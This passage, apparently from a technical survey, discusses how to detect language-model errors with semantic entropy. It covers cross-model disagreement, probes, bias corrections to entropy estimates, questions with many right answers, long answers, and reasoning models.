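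Hamidieh and colleagues compared a score based on two answers from each of five models with one based on ten answers from a single model, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The cross-model score raised the average AUROC by 0.15 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on CoQA. On SimpleQA, it raised the AUROC of two larger commercial models, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The single-model baseline was the average dissimilarity between answers, which is closely related but not identical to semantic entropy.

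The method cannot detect an error that all the models share. Its gains were small on TruthfulQA. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to questions with several valid answers, but shared misconceptions could be another reason.

Tan and colleagues instead have a second model read the answer, then train a probe on that model's internal state. Combining this probe with one on the original model raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ. The method needs only one extra run, plus marked answers for training.

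Li and colleagues fine-tune the model on several wordings of each right answer, hoping that its wrong answers will then vary in meaning. Their combined method raised the AUROC of semantic entropy in all nine model-dataset pairs, by an average of 0.05. Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for about half of that gain, so the benefit from diversity is closer to 0.025.

### Questions with many right answers

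Entropy can also be high when the model has made no error. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) gives the example of the question "What is a date?", where "date" could mean a fruit, a day or a romantic meeting. A model that gives all three answers has high semantic entropy even though each answer is reasonable.

One proposal is to ask a judge whether each sampled answer is adequate and use the share of adequate answers as a confidence measure. It was tested on OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. On 50 ambiguous questions about passages, a language model's judgements of adequacy predicted correctness better than semantic entropy did, even when people grouped the answers by hand, so grouping errors cannot explain the gap.

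However, the comparison favours the judge in two ways. The judge can read the passage, which gives it information that the class sizes lack. Ilia and Aziz also divide each entropy by the logarithm of the number of observed classes, which removes much of what semantic entropy normally measures. An even split between two meanings then gets the same maximum score as a sample of ten different meanings.

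A bias correction can make an entropy estimate more accurate and also make false alarms more common. Suppose a user asks for a piece by Beethoven, and the model chooses evenly among ten real ones, so its error rate is zero and any flag is a false alarm. With ten sampled answers and the earlier threshold of 2.0 nats, the refined digamma estimate flags this question 78% of the time, compared with 13% for the plug-in estimate.

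The correction can also put two questions in the wrong order. Suppose the model answers the Beethoven question with one favourite piece eight times and two others once each, all of them real. On a history question, it gives the right year six times and a wrong year four times. As before with these class sizes, the plug-in estimate is slightly higher for the history question. Chao-Shen reverses the order and puts the Beethoven question, which has no errors, well above the history question.

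The corrections usually raise the entropy estimate most when the sampled answers have many meanings, as they often do for questions with many right answers. Questions in BioASQ, where the plug-in errors were largest for most models, can have up to 15 reference answers, so some of the improvement in accuracy there may come from measuring harmless variety more precisely.

Cross-model comparison has the same weakness. Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement between models was a poor guide to errors on XSum, a summarisation dataset, because models can write many different valid summaries. A score that helps detect self-consistent errors on factual questions can therefore raise false alarms on open-ended tasks.

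### Long answers and newer models

The bias formulas depend only on the number of answers and the distribution they come from, so they apply to models of any size. The detection results are harder to generalise. McCabe and Huang tested models with up to 32 billion parameters on factual questions and arithmetic problems, while McCabe and colleagues tested models with up to 12 billion on one-sentence answers.

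A longer answer can have higher entropy than a shorter one even if its claims are just as reliable. Suppose a paragraph makes 20 independent claims, and the model gives one version of each claim 90% of the time and another version 10% of the time. The entropy is 0.33 nats per claim and 6.5 nats for the whole paragraph. Two such paragraphs would agree on every claim only 2% of the time, so in a sample of ten, nearly every paragraph would form its own class, and a count-only score could hardly distinguish one question from another. Nguyen and colleagues found that length can cause problems even within a single sentence.

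Checking each claim separately, as Farquhar and colleagues did for biographies, avoids adding up the entropies of unrelated claims. But it takes 18 new answers per claim, or 360 for this paragraph, and the small-sample bias would be larger because each entropy would be estimated from only four answers.

Newer models may have the opposite problem on short factual questions. If larger models concentrate more probability on one answer, all the samples for a question will agree more often. The plug-in estimate will then have less bias to correct, but more of the remaining errors may have zero entropy. The low single-model AUROCs for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fit this pattern, but SimpleQA is difficult and both models are old by late-2026 standards.

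*When Thinking Hurts* (2026) studies a model that reasons before it answers, in the narrower setting of yes-or-no questions about images. On two benchmarks, answer entropy detected errors with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.60, while reasoning entropy had AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.77. A yes-or-no question has only two answers, so unseen meanings are unlikely to explain the weak result for answer entropy. On these benchmarks, the reasoning contained information about errors that the final answer did not.

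Reasoning models also write more text before each answer, so repeated sampling takes more compute. If users draw fewer answers as a result, the bias may matter more even if the model's answers vary less.
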